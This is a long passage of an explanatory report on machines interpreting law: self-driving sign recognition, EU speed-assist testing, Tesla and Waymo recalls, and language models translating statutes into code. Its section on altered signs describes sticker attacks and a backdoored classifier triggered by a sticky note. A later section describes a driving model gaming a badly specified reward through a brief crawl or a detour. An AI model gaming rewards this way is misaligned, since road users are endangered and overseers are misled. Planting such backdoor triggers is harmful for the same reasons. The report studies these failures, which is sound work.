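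Signs can also contradict each other, even when the camera reads each one correctly. If workers put up a temporary limit of 50 km/h and forget to cover the permanent 80 km/h sign, a better camera won't help the car choose between them. ISO/TC 204 points out that an automated vehicle must then "adjudicate in the field".

A model can also fail in conditions that its training did not include. The International Transport Forum gives the example of a self-driving bus that was trained in a warm climate and may not work properly in snow and fog. Most drivers would recognise a stop sign with snow stuck to its lower half, but a model trained in a warm country may never have seen one. Developers can add such images to the training set or restrict where the vehicle operates, but only if someone has thought of the condition first.

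### Deliberately altered signs

Most research on altered signs concerns changes that a person would barely notice or would dismiss as graffiti. The Forum summarises two well-known examples. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign in a calculated pattern, and an image classifier consistently classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019) instead tampered with a model's training. The model recognised stop signs reliably, but it output "speed limit" when a yellow sticky note was attached, and the fault survived retraining with new data. Ordinary tests would not have revealed this fault, because it appeared only when the sticky note was present.

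In 2017, Lu and colleagues replied to the early sticker research. They argued that a moving vehicle captures images of a sign from many distances and angles, so a pattern that fools a classifier in one image will probably not fool it in all of them. They limited this claim to the technology of the time, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) later reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition.

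Wang and colleagues ran a broader test on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from top-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods of hiding signs from a model. Because carmakers do not disclose their software, the researchers designed the altered signs against two publicly available models and then checked whether they also worked on the cars. They used two kinds of sign, but not every car could read both, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, method and model.

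Two of the 30 combinations had an effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfers between models. In both, the same car failed to display the stop sign in all three runs, though it still read altered speed limit signs correctly.

Wang and colleagues suggest that stored detections are one reason for the attacks' low success rate, since an altered sign must escape detection throughout the approach. Storage cannot be the whole explanation, because in their tests the one car that did not store detections resisted every attack, and the car that failed did store them.

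The researchers tested on a rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons and at 5 mph. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the camera had about six times as many chances to detect the sign as it would at 30 mph. The attacks might succeed more often at normal speeds or in poor light. The results suggest that one altered sign is unlikely to fool every car on the road, although one model missed the stop sign every time.

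### Intelligent speed assistance in the European Union

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance. The system determines the speed limit from cameras, maps or both, displays it, and either warns a driver who exceeds it or reduces engine power. The driver can override the system or switch it off, but it turns back on the next time the car starts. EU law therefore relies on machines to read road signs, though the European Commission's regulation describes the system as "best-effort" assistance and leaves the driver responsible for obeying the actual limit.

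To gain approval, a system must determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance in a road test and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road: urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways or similar. The score is:

accuracy = distance driven with the correct limit / total distance × 100%

The route is 400 km long. Each type of road must make up at least 25% of it, and at least 15% must be driven in darkness. The manufacturer, the testers and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand. In a separate test, the testers put up at least three different speed limit signs that are not in the car's map, and the car must display each new limit within two seconds of passing the sign.

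The requirements apply only to signs that meet national standards, have no significant damage, are completely uncovered and are in clear view for at least one second, with no fog, heavy rain or snow affecting visibility. These conditions exclude most of the physical problems on the ISO committee's list.

The 90% score also hides errors where they matter most, at changes in the speed limit. Suppose a 400 km route has 200 changes, and a car gets 50 of them wrong for 200 metres each. It displays the wrong limit for 10 km, so it scores 97.5% by distance despite getting a quarter of the changes wrong.

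Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation that is also preparing a risk rating for insurers, found this pattern in real cars. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, describes how it scored three cars both by distance and at each change of limit. The figures for all three appear in Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*:

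| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three systems would meet the EU's overall requirement of 90% by distance. Auto Express reported failures "25% of the time" in its headline, but the MG displayed the wrong limit for under 9% of the distance and got about a quarter of the speed limit changes wrong. Thatcham drove a little over 4,500 miles, a substantial test, but three cars cannot represent the whole market. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Thatcham estimates that the three systems represent 10% of those in new cars.

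The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW made fewer but larger errors. All three cars sometimes displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 or 100 mph, which Thatcham says are not legal limits in Britain. The software could reject these readings by checking them against a simple hand-coded list of valid limits. If the car's cruise control follows the displayed limit, a false reading can cause sudden braking or acceleration.

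Euro NCAP, the independent body that gives cars safety ratings, recently made its tests harder. According to its *On-road driving*, it used a 100 km route until 2025. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP rated the speed assistance in both the 2024 MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, as "adequate". Thatcham later found that the MG made more than twice as many errors as the BMW where the speed limit changed.

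A draft protocol from Euro NCAP (2024) for the 2026 tests gives points for scoring above 80% both by distance and by event, over at least 2,000 km in several countries. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* reports that a car now needs at least 80% for speed limit recognition to earn five stars. If the two organisations count events in the same way, the MG's 74.3% would be too low.

These ratings influence buyers but do not change what the law requires. *Article 14 Review and reporting* (2020), part of the EU's main vehicle safety regulation, requires the Commission to evaluate the accuracy and error rate of speed assistance under real driving conditions and to propose new legislation where appropriate. According to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026), the Commission has committed to evaluating the regulation in 2027.

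### How much of this is interpretation

People usually do most of the work of interpreting the law before the car encounters a sign. They write the stopping routine, although some vehicles learn it from examples instead. They also choose the classes the model can recognise, so a model without a "give way" class can never recognise a give-way sign. They label the training images too. An annotator who sees a stop sign lying in the back of a road crew's van has to decide whether to label it. If the annotators label every red octagon, the car may brake for the van.

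The EU has done some of this work publicly, in a regulation that catalogues each member state's speed limit signs and the "expected system feedback" for each. In the road test, a reading counts as correct if it matches either the legal limit or the catalogue. For approval purposes, the regulation also replaces the rules on national speed limits with simpler ones that a machine can follow, letting a system ignore conditions such as weather and time of day and assume the most common case. In France, the usual motorway limit falls from 130 to 110 km/h in rain, but a car that displays 130 in the rain can still score as correct.

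The model plays a larger part in borderline cases. A court could decide whether a badly faded stop sign still binds drivers, and would give reasons. In the car, the answer depends on whether the probability exceeds the threshold. The standard for how legible a sign must be results from thousands of labelled images and the threshold an engineer chose. Nobody wrote that standard down, and it may change with the next software update.

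When signs contradict each other, the software also has to give one rule priority over another, as the developer of the solid-line program did by ranking its exceptions. The EU's sign test does not cover this, because testers must place the signs so that the system never has more than one in view.

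## How a vehicle learns what a traffic rule requires

In the stop-sign designs above, a model recognises the sign and engineers usually write the code for what the car does next. Some driving systems also learn how to respond. Developers train a model on recordings of human drivers, let it practise in a simulator that gives rewards and penalties, or do both. Such a car may stop at stop lines even though nobody has written code for them or specified how slow counts as stopping.

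### Imitating human drivers

To train a model by imitation, developers collect pairs of situations and actions. A situation s includes the camera images, the car's speed and the positions of other road users, and an action a is what the driver did next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, to bring its predictions as close as possible to the recorded actions:

minimise (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − f(sᵢ; θ))²

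Here N is the number of recorded pairs, and f(sᵢ; θ) is the action the model predicts in situation i. The formula includes the drivers' actions but not the law's requirements, so the model learns a rule only to the extent that the drivers followed it.

Suppose developers record 100 drivers at a stop line and note the lowest speed each one reached before crossing:

| Lowest speed | Drivers |
|---|---|
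| 0 mph | 20 |
| 4 mph | 70 |
| 8 mph | 10 |

If the model predicts one speed for all of them, the best choice is the average, (20 × 0 + 70 × 4 + 10 × 8) / 100 = 3.6 mph, which has an average squared error of 4.64. Always predicting a full stop would give an error of 17.6, nearly four times as large, so training favors 3.6 mph over the full stop that the law requires.

Other training objectives produce other kinds of rolling stop. A model that predicts the most common action will cross at 4 mph, while one that learns the whole distribution of actions and picks from it at random will stop one time in five.

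Even the 20 full stops may not teach the model to stop for the sign. Suppose 16 of those drivers stopped because another car was crossing in front of them, and nobody else met crossing traffic. The model can predict all 16 stops from the crossing car without using the sign. Only 4 of the other 84 drivers stopped at the empty junction, so the model learns to give way to traffic and otherwise to keep rolling.

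### Filtering the recordings

Developers can delete the drivers who rolled and train on the rest, but then somebody has to define "stop". With a cut-off of 5 mph, the filter keeps 90 of the 100 drivers, who still average 3.1 mph. A cut-off of exactly zero has the same problem with noisy sensors as the temporal-logic definition of `stopped`. Unlike that definition, this one is in a data-preparation script, where a lawyer is unlikely to look for it.

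A strict filter also leaves few examples. Only four of the remaining drivers stopped at an empty junction, the case the model most needs to learn. Developers can add simulated examples. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) accepts that synthetic data can help with rare cases but warns that it can introduce new biases. Whoever writes the simulation has to decide how the simulated drivers behave at the line.

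### Rewards in simulation

In reward learning (reinforcement learning), the model tries out actions in a simulator, and training makes actions that lead to a higher total reward more likely. The objective is:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The function r gives the reward for taking action a in situation s at time t. E means the average over many simulated drives, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The law appears in this formula only if a developer writes a term for it into r.

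For example, a developer might deduct 1 point for every second of driving, 1,000 points for a collision and P points for crossing a stop line without stopping. Suppose a full stop takes 3 seconds longer than a rolling one and the junction is empty. Ignoring γ, the model learns to stop if P is more than 3 and to roll if it is less. With P set at 10, it stops at the empty junction but rolls if stopping would mean missing a gap in traffic and waiting 12 seconds for the next one. The reward lets the vehicle skip the stop to avoid a long delay, which the law does not allow drivers to do.

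Raising P does not remove the problem. If P were 2,000, the model would learn to collide rather than cross the line, for instance when a lorry behind it fails to brake. Every penalty, like the weights behind the stop-sign threshold, sets a trade-off that no statute specifies.

A model can also exploit a badly specified reward by earning points in a way the developer did not intend, which is an example of misalignment. Suppose the simulator counts a car as stopped if a single speed reading falls below 0.5 mph. The model may learn to slow to 0.4 mph for a tenth of a second, during which it moves about 2 centimetres, and then accelerate. It avoids the penalty without giving itself time to look for traffic. Or suppose driving across the forecourt of a petrol station on the corner takes 2 seconds longer than rolling over the line. This adds less time than a 3-second stop, so the model learns to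 take the detour.

Many developers combine the two methods. A model trained only on recordings can drift into positions that the recorded drivers never got into, such as half a metre too far left, and it has no examples of how to recover. A simulator lets it practise. One way to combine them is to minimise:

imitation error − λ × expected reward

The number λ determines how far the reward can move the model away from human habits. Even if P is high, the model may still roll when λ is low, because the recorded drivers did.

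### Tesla's rolling stop

Rolling stops have also come from code. In October 2020, Tesla released software for its "Full Self-Driving" driver assistance that let cars roll through all-way stops, junctions where traffic from every direction must stop. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, lists seven conditions for this:

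- the driver had enabled the function in the settings
- the car was approaching an all-way stop
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- visibility was sufficient
- every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The 5.6 mph figure equals 2.5 metres per second, which is presumably the number in the code.

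Tesla's developers could have written this list of conditions while reading the law correctly. They replaced a duty to stop with a judgement about when stopping mattered, and a rolling stop arguably does least harm at an empty, slow junction with good visibility. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries from the feature. But according to the recall report, entering a junction without a complete stop may increase the risk of a collision. The conditions also protect only the road users the car detects.

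Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022, decided on a recall the day after the second meeting, and switched the function off through a software update. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. The function had been available for 15 months by then.

A car that learned to roll from recordings could look exactly the same to someone standing at the junction, but the regulator would have a different job:

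| | Written by developers | Learned from drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | A figure in the code | Depends on the recorded drivers |
| When the car rolls | When seven listed conditions hold | When the scene resembles those in which drivers rolled |
| How to find out | Read the code | Test many junctions and examine the training data |
| How to remove it | Disable the function | Filter and retrain, or add an explicit limit |

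A larger recall a year later also involved incomplete stops. Fortune (2023) reports that it covered all 362,758 vehicles with the beta version of Full Self-Driving, and that NHTSA listed these stops among its examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions. The examples describe what the cars did, which could have come from written code or a trained model.

### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, repeatedly broke this kind of rule in late 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), and in December Waymo filed a recall report covering 3,067 vehicles (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

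According to the recall report, the cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then set off again too early. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This had not caused the problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes led the software to classify the stopped car as blocking the bus and to drive it on to clear the road. That helps a city bus pull out, but it is dangerous when children are getting off a school bus.

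Waymo's report does not specify whether the changed predictions came from a trained model. People had designed the duty to make way as a feature, so this looks more like a conflict between rules in defeasible logic, with the wrong rule given priority, than a clear case of a car learning a bad rule from human drivers. The fix reversed the order, so that staying still for a school bus took priority over moving out of the way.

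Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted more violations:

- In a letter dated 20 November, the district reported an average of 1.5 violations a week, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November that updates were in place, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Some of these may have involved cars still awaiting the update.
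- By early December the total was 20, in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.
- By mid-January 2026 it was 24, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports.

Four more violations in about six weeks is fewer than 1.5 a week, but that period included the winter holidays, when school buses do not run. Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient.

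One of the January violations had a different immediate cause: a person gave the car wrong information. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The software contributed because it needed a person's answer and acted on it. The board has not announced a probable cause.

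NHTSA was still investigating in November 2026, when it opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, and that NHTSA will look for their causes. Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), reports that the total number of incidents is confidential.

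Violations continued after the fix, but their rate could have fallen sharply even though most incidents came later. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, whereas NHTSA's investigation ran for almost a year afterwards. Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the authorities act.

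### Tesla's driver assistance at red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a broader investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, covering an estimated 2.9 million Teslas. Unlike a Waymo taxi, these cars need an attentive driver, who remains responsible for obeying traffic law. NHTSA started with 58 reported incidents, which included 14 crashes or fires and injured 23 people.

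Many of the reports concerned red lights. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report of cars that failed to stop fully, set off before the light changed or displayed the wrong signal. In six other reports, a car entered a junction on red and crashed, and four of these crashes caused injuries. Further reports described cars moving into oncoming lanes.

The reports do not point to a single cause. A car that displays a green light when the signal is red has a fault in perception. But at least some of the cars that crashed had stopped before driving into the junction. They may have recognised the red light and later misread it, perhaps by following a signal for another lane, or the part that plans the car's movements may have failed. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable problem with its layout or its map. NHTSA understood that Tesla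 had since taken action there, but similar junctions may still cause the same fault.

By 3 December 2025, complaints had risen from 44 to 62, although publicity about the investigation may have prompted some of them. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to reconstruct each crash from 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla had to state how the system classified the signals, whether that classification conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. Those answers could distinguish a perception fault from a planning fault, but they would not necessarily show whether the plan came from imitation, a reward or ordinary code. A year later, NHTSA does not appear to have published a cause.

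*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a fatal crash in New Jersey. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but why the car did not stop remains unknown. In October 2026, NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the agency had not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

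### Habits that no longer fit

A model can learn the right behaviour for the roads in its training data and repeat it where the law is different. Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign permits the turn. A model developed in California would have been trained on thousands of lawful turns on red. At a New York City junction with no turn sign, the camera image could look much the same, and the model would probably turn.

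The law can also change after the recordings are made. Since January 2022, Britain's Highway Code has advised drivers turning into a road to give way to pedestrians waiting to cross it, but recordings from 2021 show the older practice. Retraining on new recordings helps only once drivers change their behaviour, so a model that imitates the average driver will adopt a new rule no faster than drivers do.

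This failure differs from reward exploitation because the training target may have been good when the developers chose it. More training on the same data would reinforce the learned behavior. A developer has to notice that the conditions have changed, and then add examples, supply the new rule directly or keep the car out of those conditions.

Waymo has used the last of these remedies twice. In one 2026 recall, NHTSA described software that could let a car enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. The fault resembles behaviour learned on open motorways and misapplied to a closed one, but the notice does not attribute it to learning. According to Waymo (2026), the company stopped motorway driving while it looked for the causes, began updating the cars on 16 June and started to resume motorway service on 25 June. In another recall, cars could slow down and then drive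 into standing water on higher-speed roads. The interim remedy was tighter weather limits and updated maps (NHTSA, 2026).

### The case for learning

A car that follows a written rule exactly can get stuck. The formal version of the stop-line rule required a gap of at least 67 metres in traffic moving at 30 mph. If a car passes every 4 seconds, the gaps are only about 54 metres, so a vehicle following the formula will wait at the line until traffic thins out. Human drivers edge forward, or another driver slows down to let them in. A model trained on recordings can learn to recognise when another driver is making room, a skill that is very hard to write as a formula.

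Learning also helps with situations nobody listed. The program for the solid white line could mistake a queue at a red light for an obstruction and overtake it. Recorded drivers almost always wait behind such a queue, so a model that imitates them will probably wait too, even if nobody has defined "obstruction". The model may also respond sensibly to a mattress in the road or a police officer's gesture if its training included something similar.

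Imitating other drivers is a fault when those drivers are breaking the law. Five of the six vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January were ordinary passenger vehicles. A model that had learned only to copy surrounding traffic would have passed the bus without requesting human help.

### Explicit limits around a learned driver

Developers can keep the learned driver and check its plans against written limits before the car acts:

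```
plan = learned_driver(scene)

if crosses_stop_line(plan) and not stops_first(plan):
    plan = stop_at_line(scene)
```

With this check, the car stops at the line even if every recorded driver rolled through it. Reviewers can read the limit, a court can compare it with the law, and developers can change it the day the law changes. Developers can also log how often the check rejects a plan to see which rules the model has failed to learn.

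Like any hand-coded rule, the check needs definitions and exceptions, and it depends on perception. If the model misses the stop sign, `crosses_stop_line` never becomes true and the check has no effect. In the Austin case, a rule against passing an active school bus would also have failed if it had relied on the remote assistant's answer.

Limits on where and when a car drives need less interpretation. Waymo did not need to know why its cars entered construction zones before keeping them off motorways. Such a limit is crude because it also prevents all lawful motorway trips, but it works while the cause is still unknown.

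Explicit limits best suit duties that have few exceptions and serious consequences if broken, such as staying stopped for a school bus. When to merge depends much more on what other drivers do, so a fixed formula would either keep the car from merging or need constant revision. Many rules fall between these two, and developers will disagree about how to handle them.

### Theory and practice in driving tests

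Human learners in Britain must pass a theory test before they take a practical one. The theory test includes questions about rules and video clips of developing hazards. It can cover situations that may not arise during the practical test, such as a level crossing. The practical test checks whether the candidate can drive, since someone who knows the rules may still be unable to control the car.

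A driving model trained only on recordings and rewards can be tested only on the practical part of a driving test, because it has no statement of the rules that an examiner could check. Practical tests need many repetitions. If a car stops correctly at 300 randomly chosen stop signs, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails at fewer than 1% of similar signs, since a car with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.049). The result applies only to signs like those in the sample and provides no evidence about how the car responds to school buses.

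In its 2025 report, the International Transport Forum finds that regulating human drivers and vehicles separately does not suit automated vehicles, which combine the two. It expects scenario tests to be central to assessing these vehicles, but warns that rare cases lack data and that manufacturers may tune a vehicle to pass known scenarios. It therefore wants authorities to keep updating and randomising the tests.

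A developer could add a language model that answers driving theory questions, but a correct answer would be weak evidence of how the vehicle drives unless the same knowledge controlled the brakes. Likewise, the 80 drivers who rolled over the stop line in the example had presumably all passed a test on what a stop sign means.

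## Language models that encode or apply legal text

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can put a law into effect in two ways. It can do the work of a developer who codes rules by hand, writing code from a statute once for people to inspect and then run. Or it can read the law afresh in each case and give the answer itself, which is machine interpretation applied to a legal text instead of a road sign.

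### What stays fixed and what can vary

Take an invented benefit for people with no more than $3,000 in savings, not counting retirement accounts. A model that writes code might produce:

```
countable = total_savings - retirement_accounts
eligible  = countable <= 3000
```

When a language model translates a legal rule into code, a caseworker can check the code against the rule. A model that applies the rule directly takes the rule and an applicant's bank statements and outputs a decision on whether the applicant qualifies, usually with reasons.

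A model's direct answer can change from one run to the next, because models usually choose each word partly at random. Developers can reduce the randomness with the temperature setting, but the answer may also change when the company that runs the model updates it. If a model finds an applicant eligible in 70% of runs, two applicants with identical facts will get different answers 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Code would give them the same answer, although a mistake in it would affect every applicant.

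In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) also point out that a model's written reasoning can mislead readers about how it reached its answer, whereas a program's result always comes from the steps written in it. They test a combination of the two, in which the model writes a new program for each case and a computer runs it.

| | Code written once | Direct answer in each case | New program in each case |
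|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The program, until someone changes it | The legal text given to the model | The legal text and the way the computer runs programs |
| Can vary between runs | Nothing, if the facts are the same | The reading of the law, the facts picked out and the arithmetic | The reading of the law and the facts picked out |
| Open to inspection | The whole program, before anyone uses it | The answer and the stated reasons | The program behind each answer |

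### Benefits rules and tax provisions

The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* describes four Georgetown University experiments published in March 2025. The experiments covered food assistance and Medicaid (the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes) in seven states.

1. The team asked ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o general questions about who is eligible.
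2. It gave a model the official policy documents and asked for summaries of the rules.
3. It gave GPT-4o a list of predefined rules and asked for the values that apply in a particular programme and state.
4. It asked a model to write eligibility software, using three designs that differed in their inputs and in how much guidance the model received.

The chatbots' answers were mixed in quality, and the wrong ones often sounded confident. Models wrote better code when the prompt was detailed and the policy's logic was simple. They still needed outside knowledge and people to check the results for complex policies. Most of the experiments date from the summer of 2024 and used models that are now several generations old.

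The third experiment suggests a cautious way to divide the work, in which a person writes the rule and the model fills in the values. Given "income must be below X for a household of size N", the model only has to find X. A caseworker checking the result against the policy document can spot one wrong number far more easily than a page of misplaced conditions.

Lorenzo and colleagues tested models on translating legal provisions into Catala, the language that places code beside the statute, using a benchmark that pairs provisions with published translations. They tried putting a few examples in the prompt and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on such pairs. The results suggested that automating the translation is feasible, in contrast to earlier attempts to turn legal language into formal code.

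However, a benchmark like this measures agreement with the people who wrote the reference translations. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, warns that a program can score well because it encodes the grader's reading of the rule, even if that reading is wrong.

### The Highway Code in restricted English

In *You Take the High Road, and I’ll Take the Low Road*, Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to translate rules about junctions into Logical English, the restricted English that converts to Prolog. The model split each rule into sentences, extracted the subject, the action, the word expressing duty or permission, and the conditions, then fitted these into sentence templates. A syntax checker sent any errors back to the model for correction.

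Three reviewers judged the translations of four rules. By majority vote, they found:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the step-by-step reasoning correct? | Yes for 4 of 4 rules |
| Was the translation faithful to the source? | Yes for 3 of 4 |
| Was the final translation correct? | Yes for 1 of 4 |
| Did the model fix an error the checker had found? | Yes for 0 of 2 |

Four rules are too few to estimate an error rate, but the reviewers found that the translation of rule 173 left out relevant content, even though it had passed the syntax check on the first attempt and they had accepted the model's reasoning.

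A separate worked example covers rule 175, on traffic lights. Drivers must stop behind the line unless the light is green. At amber they may go on only if they have already crossed the line, or are so close to it that stopping might cause a collision. In shorthand, the model's translation was:

```
must_stop_behind_line  if  not green
may_go_on              if  amber and (past_line or collision_risk)
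```

Suppose the light turns amber just after the car has crossed the line. Amber is not green, so the program concludes both that the car must stop behind the line and that it can go on. In the Highway Code, the second sentence is clearly an exception to the first, but the translation does not rank the two rules, whereas the solid-line program ranked its rules with `r2 > r1`. A syntax checker cannot find this fault because both rules are well formed. The researchers' design includes later tests against driving scenarios, which could find it.

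### Dutch permit rules

The Dutch government runs a website, the Omgevingsloket, where people answer questions about a planned activity and learn whether they need a permit. Experts wrote the decision models behind it, which consist of linked tables of conditions and results. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to write 95 of these models from the legal text.

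Every prompt included one example of a finished decision model, and some also listed the questions the website asks and the possible results. Graus generated each model five times with different examples, then ran 58 of the generated models on every combination of answers, 13,080 in total. On average, these models gave the same result as the official model in 51% to 53% of cases.

Results varied widely around the average. When Graus counted only the best of the five attempts, 19 of the 58 models matched the official one completely and another 10 matched it in at least 90% of cases. The law and the questions were the same in each attempt, so changing the example could determine whether the code was right. An agency with no official model for comparison wouldn't know which attempt to keep.

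These figures probably understate what the method can do. Graus had turned off the language model's step-by-step reasoning. Also, 17 of the 24 official models that decide which regulatory regime applies contained a placeholder that is always false, so they always returned the same result.

Code that looks like the official version may behave differently. One generated model about wind turbine noise scored 0.85 out of 1 for structural similarity to the official model but gave the same result in only 30% of cases. Another, about alarm systems, scored 0.37 but gave the same result every time, because GPT-5.1 had only removed redundant decision steps, reducing nine to two.

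*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) also found that, among model-written versions of European Union law, similar structure did not predict similar decisions. It compared nine versions of ten provisions and used a solver, a program that searches for combinations of facts satisfying given conditions, to find cases where two versions disagreed. Some disagreements matched disputes among legal commentators, so not every difference was a mistake.

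A high percentage of matching results can also mislead. Under another of the Dutch models, a developer must notify the authorities before building a wind turbine if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor more than 2 metres across, does not belong to a wind farm of three or more turbines, and is not in the North Sea. These four yes-or-no conditions have 16 possible combinations, and only one triggers the duty. A program that always answered "no duty" would never tell a developer to notify the authorities, but it would match the official model in 15 of 16 cases, or 94%.

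### Code that runs but encodes the wrong rule

Generated code that runs and reads well but misstates the legal rule is more dangerous than code that crashes, because the developer notices a crash. Wiles gives three examples of such code from a session with GPT-4 in January 2024. That model is now far out of date, so the session is weak evidence of how often current models fail, but it shows how such errors escape notice.

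Wiles asked for translations of four short rules into input/output logic. Three of them ran and looked right but were wrong.

The first rule required people to leave a room if they were blond or not wearing a tie. GPT-4 wrote a check that returned "true" for everybody. Three of its four tests expected "true", so the check appeared to work. In the fourth, it wrongly returned "true" for Alice, who wore a tie and was not blond.

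The next faulty translation was of a rule that a manager's secretary must write down whatever the manager is obliged to do. The code did not check whether the person whose obligation triggered the secretary's duty was a manager. GPT-4 had written in a comment that one test should produce no duty, "as Dave is not a manager", but the program imposed the duty anyway.

The last rule required satellites to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. GPT-4 found a function that returns the distance between two places and connected it to live satellite data. But the function measures distance along the Earth's surface and ignores altitude. If a satellite is 400 kilometres directly above the station, the function returns zero and the code reports a breach, although the satellite is twice as far away as the rule requires. A test with two spacecraft at the same latitude and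 longitude but different altitudes exposes the error.

Ground distance was a defensible reading of the rule for the drone near a runway, but it is not for two spacecraft. The mistake is at least on the cautious side. Because both spacecraft are above the surface, the true distance near the limit is always greater than the ground distance, so the code would raise false alarms but would not miss a real breach.

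Wiles accepted all three translations in 2024 and found the errors only while preparing the 2026 paper.

The wind turbine rule gives a shorter example. A model might write:

```
# Notify before building, except in the North Sea
# or in a wind farm of three or more turbines.
def must_notify(t):
    return (t.generates_electricity and t.rotor_m > 2
            and not (t.in_north_sea and t.farm_size >= 3))
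```

The comment states the rule correctly, but the last line has `and` where it needs `or`. The code exempts a turbine only if it is both in the North Sea and in a large wind farm. For electricity-generating turbines with 100-metre rotors, the results are:

| Turbine | What the rule requires | What the code returns |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, on land | Notify | Notify |
| In a farm of 50, in the North Sea | No duty | No duty |
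| In a farm of 5, on land | No duty | Notify |

A developer who tests typical cases would probably choose the first two, because offshore turbines are usually in large farms. The third exposes the error because only one exception applies. The code is wrong for 2 of the 16 combinations of answers.

Tax software can pass a test and still contain errors. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) gives the example of a program that charges everyone the same rate even though the law sets progressive rates. The program passes a test that checks whether people with higher incomes pay more tax, because at a flat 20%, someone with $20,000 pays $4,000 and someone with $40,000 pays $8,000. A better test would check whether the second person pays more than twice as much.

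### Direct answers compared with generated programs

Jurayj and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 invented American tax cases. Researchers had edited nine sections of the tax code to remove ambiguity, so every case had one right answer. In the direct method, the model read the statutes and the case and stated the tax owed. In the other, it wrote a Prolog program. If the program failed to run or took more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer and left the case to a human professional.

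| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, program | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, program with human-coded statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 |

OpenAI's o3 got more cases right and fewer wrong when it wrote programs than when it answered directly, although its programs left 10 cases unanswered. GPT-5 also made fewer mistakes with programs, but it gave far fewer correct answers. Its programs answered 66 cases and got 13 of them (20%) wrong, compared with 24% for direct answers. Most of the reduction in GPT-5's wrong answers therefore came from leaving cases unanswered.

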